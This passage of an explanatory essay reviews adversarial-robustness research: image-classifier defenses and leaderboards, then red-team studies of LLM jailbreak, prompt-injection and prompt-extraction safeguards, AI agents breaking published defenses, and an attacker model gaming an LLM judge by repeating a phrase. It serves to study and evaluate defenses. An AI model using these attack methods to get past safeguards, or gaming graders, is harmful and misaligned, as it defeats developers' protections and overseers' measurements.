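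Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the code. The code squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and, for the attack, took another logarithm. The resulting rounding errors ruined the gradients, much as they had in distilled networks. When the researchers removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and used Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference objective, accuracy dropped below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, started five times from different random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way. These changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

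An attack that broke one defense may not break a similar one. Another of the thirteen produced logits near 0 for one class and near −200 for the rest, which reminded the researchers of distillation, so they tried dividing the logits by a large constant. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. This defense chooses a label by measuring how far the image's internal features are from a fixed point for each class, and attacking that distance directly reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

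### What survived

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training in 2014, and Aleksander Mądry and colleagues developed the version that withstood the 2018 study. It treats training as a contest between two goals:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change $\delta$, within the limit $\epsilon$, that gives the largest error $L$. The outer minimum is the defender's, which is to find the parameters $\theta$ that keep even this worst-case error small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point within the limit, PGD repeats small steps of the fast gradient sign method:

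$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. The network then trains on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels, and the process repeats with new examples for the updated network. Unlike defensive distillation, this training leaves the gradients usable and is meant to remove the adversarial examples themselves. It works much less well against kinds of change the training didn't include. For example, a network trained against L-infinity changes gains only limited robustness under other measures.

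Adversarial training still relies on nobody finding a much better attack. Certified defenses offer a proof instead. The best known for large networks is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the vote that is above one half, no change with an L2 distortion below

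$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee comes with a small, known chance of error.

More noise can give a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues judged that the best defenses without proofs often had robustness "orders of magnitude" greater than anyone could certify. They also pointed out that a proof covers only the images it has been computed for. It guarantees that the label won't change, but the label may still be wrong.

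### How robust are the best classifiers now?

RobustBench is the standard public leaderboard of robust image classifiers (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021). It tests each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are forms of PGD with different objectives, one looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and one uses no gradients. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, random choices or optimization loops because no standard test is reliable for them. These features are the usual sources of obfuscated gradients. The leaderboard also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

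On CIFAR-10, the leading model classifies 93.68% of images correctly without an attack and 73.71% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The attacker can therefore turn about one in five images from right to wrong. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. Mądry's 2018 model scores 44.04% under attack, and an ordinary network scores zero. On CIFAR-100, a related but harder data set with 100 classes, RobustBench lists the top model at 42.66% under attack and 75.22% without.

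Later attacks still overturn claimed gains on the leaderboard, but the drops are smaller than they used to be. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, raised the leading model's AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An adaptive attack using BPDA then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the unmodified model.

Certified models do much worse on this task. One from 2020 has a provable accuracy of 32.24% at the same limit. The attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, just above the proven minimum. It classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

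Robust models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Among those tested against L-infinity changes, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier. The gap was 13.06 points on ImageNet, where the attacker's limit is 4/255, and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. Some of this gap arises because robust models use older or smaller designs. When all the models tested against L-infinity changes were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. For the 20 CIFAR-10 models tested against L2 changes, it was 3.50. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because the exact one had no available figure. The leading robust CIFAR-10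 model is only about one point behind the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

### Did the attackers pick easy targets?

The first two studies are unlikely to have singled out weak defenses, because one covered the earliest detection papers and the other covered every qualifying paper at a conference. Croce and colleagues provide broader evidence. For almost all the models they tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported.

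The 2020 study is more open to the objection. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defense per idea, so their sample favored novel ideas over the dozens of variants of adversarial training, which tend to hold up better. Breaking all thirteen therefore doesn't show how often published defenses fail. Outside researchers have also probably never carefully attacked most defenses. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective, but found 211 distinct defenses with public code. The record is good evidence that authors' own tests are unreliable, but weaker evidence about any particular defense that nobody has attacked.

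### Do small pixel changes matter?

Real attackers seldom have a reason to limit themselves to tiny changes. Someone disguising malware, for example, can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats well. They defend it as a precise exercise and argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

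That seems right for an attacker with the same access to the model, who has more options without the limit on changes. It is less clear for one who can't compute gradients or make many queries. The objection casts more doubt on the reported successes than on the reported failures. A defense that breaks under its own stated threat model has failed, whatever real attackers do. But a score of 73.71% against changes of 8/255 doesn't measure how the model will handle a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

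### Automating the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs its own analysis. Five years later, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do that analysis. They searched about 612,000 papers for defenses with public code and found 51 implementations, from 46 papers, that they could run. They gave an agent (a language model that can write and run programs) each defense and 1,000 images to alter. The agent succeeded if it cut the defense's accuracy by more than half.

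The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defenses, or 21%. It got 31 running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13, and a many-step attack worked on 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agents never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow. On 24 simplified defenses from a training course, the best success rate was 75%.

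These figures are now out of date. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of agents broke 37%. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models, but they are probably much higher. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new white-box attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to earlier attacks written by people.

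## Are claims about language model safeguards any more reliable?

Many claims about language model safeguards are no more reliable, because researchers went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of old attacks. The defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a language model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them.

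Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve of these defenses with adaptive attacks and broke all of them, most with success rates above 90%. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, considered language model defenses less well tested against adaptive attacks than image defenses were ten years earlier.

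### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The twelve defenses work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. For example, Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four are filters, separate classifiers that inspect what goes into or comes out of the model.
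- Two depend on a secret. One of them, MELON, runs the model again with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions anyway, the instructions for them probably came from the material it read.

All the attacks repeat a cycle of proposing inputs, scoring them and building on the best. One method follows gradients. Another uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model on the results of its own attempts. A third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they expected to work best.

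MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, a fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time.

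Some of the low starting figures owe more to the model than to the defense. Spotlighting's 1% comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped against the fixed attack either:

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
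|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it roughly halved the number of tasks the system completed. GPT-5 Mini held up better than Gemini, especially with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believed that an attack with a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

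Information about how MELON works made the search attack more successful. On a third model, Llama 3.3, the attack beat MELON 76% of the time without that information and 95% of the time with it.

Together, the human competitors did better than the automated search, succeeding in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But a scenario counted as a success for the competitors if any one of them succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run of 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

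Nasr and colleagues themselves compared language model safeguards to image defenses. An attacker can fool a model and its filter together, as Carlini and Wagner did with image classifiers and their detectors. Training on a set of existing attacks gave little protection against new ones, as with the weaker forms of adversarial training.

### Why language models are harder to test

Research on images used an agreed, if artificial, limit on how much the attacker could change the input, such as 8/255 per pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that jailbreaks have no natural equivalent. A small change to a picture of a cat matters because the picture still shows a cat, but a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was, so researchers let the attacker write anything. This leaves them with no distortion to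 measure and no obvious counterpart to the graph of accuracy against distortion that exposed the error-correcting defense.

The search is also harder because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) and can't change gradually as pixel values can. Swapping one token for another can change the model's behavior unpredictably. One well-known gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize 20 tokens. A few lines of code usually found worse cases for image classifiers than any person could, but Rando and colleagues found that people still did better than automated methods against language models. The failure of an automated attack was therefore weaker evidence of safety for language models. The gap between people and automated methods has probably narrowed since, as AI agents have begun to devise better attack algorithms.

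Grading adds another source of error. A program can check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but a person or a model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually use another language model. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't reveal any real weakness. The researchers checked all their reported successes by hand. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a panel of judges to reduce such errors.

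Grading can also make a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter built much like the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because the two catch and miss the same responses. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, so a test has to measure usefulness too.

People disagree about what counts as a break. In June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that the jailbreak wasn't real (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

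### The case for imperfect safeguards

Developers rarely claim that their safeguards are unbreakable. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google uses them in Gemini because they cost very little to run. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one part of a larger defense, since filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

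Their competition gives mixed evidence for this. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON. In another, on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so these shares probably depend as much on who submitted what as on the strength of the defense.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives better evidence that safeguards can slow attackers down. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But experts needed only 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. It argues that even a temporary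 obstacle gives governments and others time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. However, basic, public jailbreaks still worked on some new systems, and protection was often weaker outside biology.

Counting every jailbreak equally makes little sense if the aim is to limit harm. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets 0, regardless of the model's output. This scale is more informative than a success rate, but it involves more judgment, and a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores.

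### Limits enforced outside the model

Some defenses do not depend on the model's judgment. "Plan-then-execute" systems fix an agent's steps before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material can't add new steps. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their study because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, because an agent can't settle its steps in advance if they depend on what an email says.

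In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) reported that a simpler safeguard succeeded. They put three secrets, including an access token, into a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, revising its approach after each round. Five defenses, each tested alone, failed between rounds 39 and 277. Short tests would have missed these failures. For the defense that lasted longest, the worst leak score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 after 25 rounds to 0.95 by round 277.

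An output filter never gave way. It is ordinary program code that blocks any response containing text from the hidden instructions, and no attack can persuade it to make an exception. Deep and colleagues reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks with the filter, used alone or with other defenses. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

That result was close to guaranteed, because the grader checked only for exact copies of the secrets, the assistant's name or long phrases from the instructions, and the filter blocked copied text. Both could have missed a reworded or encoded secret, as the researchers acknowledge. Rando and colleagues had warned about this overlap between filter and grader.

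Another of their experiments also weakens the case for the filter. With all the other defenses in place and no filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but the worst scored 0.10. Each exposed secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of these leaks contained a word-for-word copy of a secret for the filter to stop.

The task was also unusually easy to define, because a program can search for three known strings, whereas nobody can list every way of explaining how to make a weapon. The results support two of the study's recommendations, keeping passwords out of prompts and enforcing precise rules in code. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

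### Tests of deployed safeguards

The best developer tests use people who have time and a reason to break the safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the system Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger one, which considers the model's response together with the user's request.

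Participants in a bounty program tried to get detailed answers to eight questions. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one such attack, and none that answered all eight questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its resistance to attack did not come from refusing everything.

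This is much stronger evidence than a fixed list of attacks could provide, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably more robust, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

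The result also depends on who is attacking. Participants made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version of the system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reported an automated attack that beat Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Human testers had found only one fully successful attack on those classifiers in more than 3,700 hours. The automated attack took months to develop, and AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans.

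### What a failed attack is worth

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test of this kind can prove a defense robust. The most it can do is try hard to break the defense and fail. How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on the strength of the attack. Suppose an attack never breaks a sound defense and breaks a weak one with probability $q$. When it fails, the odds that the defense is sound are multiplied by

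$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

If a defense has a 50% chance of being sound before testing, surviving an attack that breaks 5% of weak defenses raises that chance to about 51%, while surviving one that breaks 95% raises it to about 95%. In practice nobody knows $q$, the share of weak defenses an attack breaks, and the history of image defenses suggests that people who test their own work overestimate it.

The comparison with images has limits. Defensive distillation failed because it hid gradients, but Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defenses they tested, and they broke that one without gradients too. In both cases, the original tests didn't account for an attacker who would adapt.

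The defender's task also differs, since an image classifier has to label every image correctly, while a jailbreak safeguard only has to prevent certain outputs and can refuse when in doubt. Some researchers therefore expect jailbreaks to be easier to solve. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say.

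Deployment also changes what an attacker can do. Studies of image defenses mostly assumed a white-box attacker with as many attempts as needed. A company that runs its own model can hide the parameters, watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after someone finds them. Rando and colleagues caution that this secrecy and constant change also prevent outsiders from checking the company's claims. A developer has none of these advantages if anyone can download the model's parameters. Users can then switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer can't repair copies already in use.
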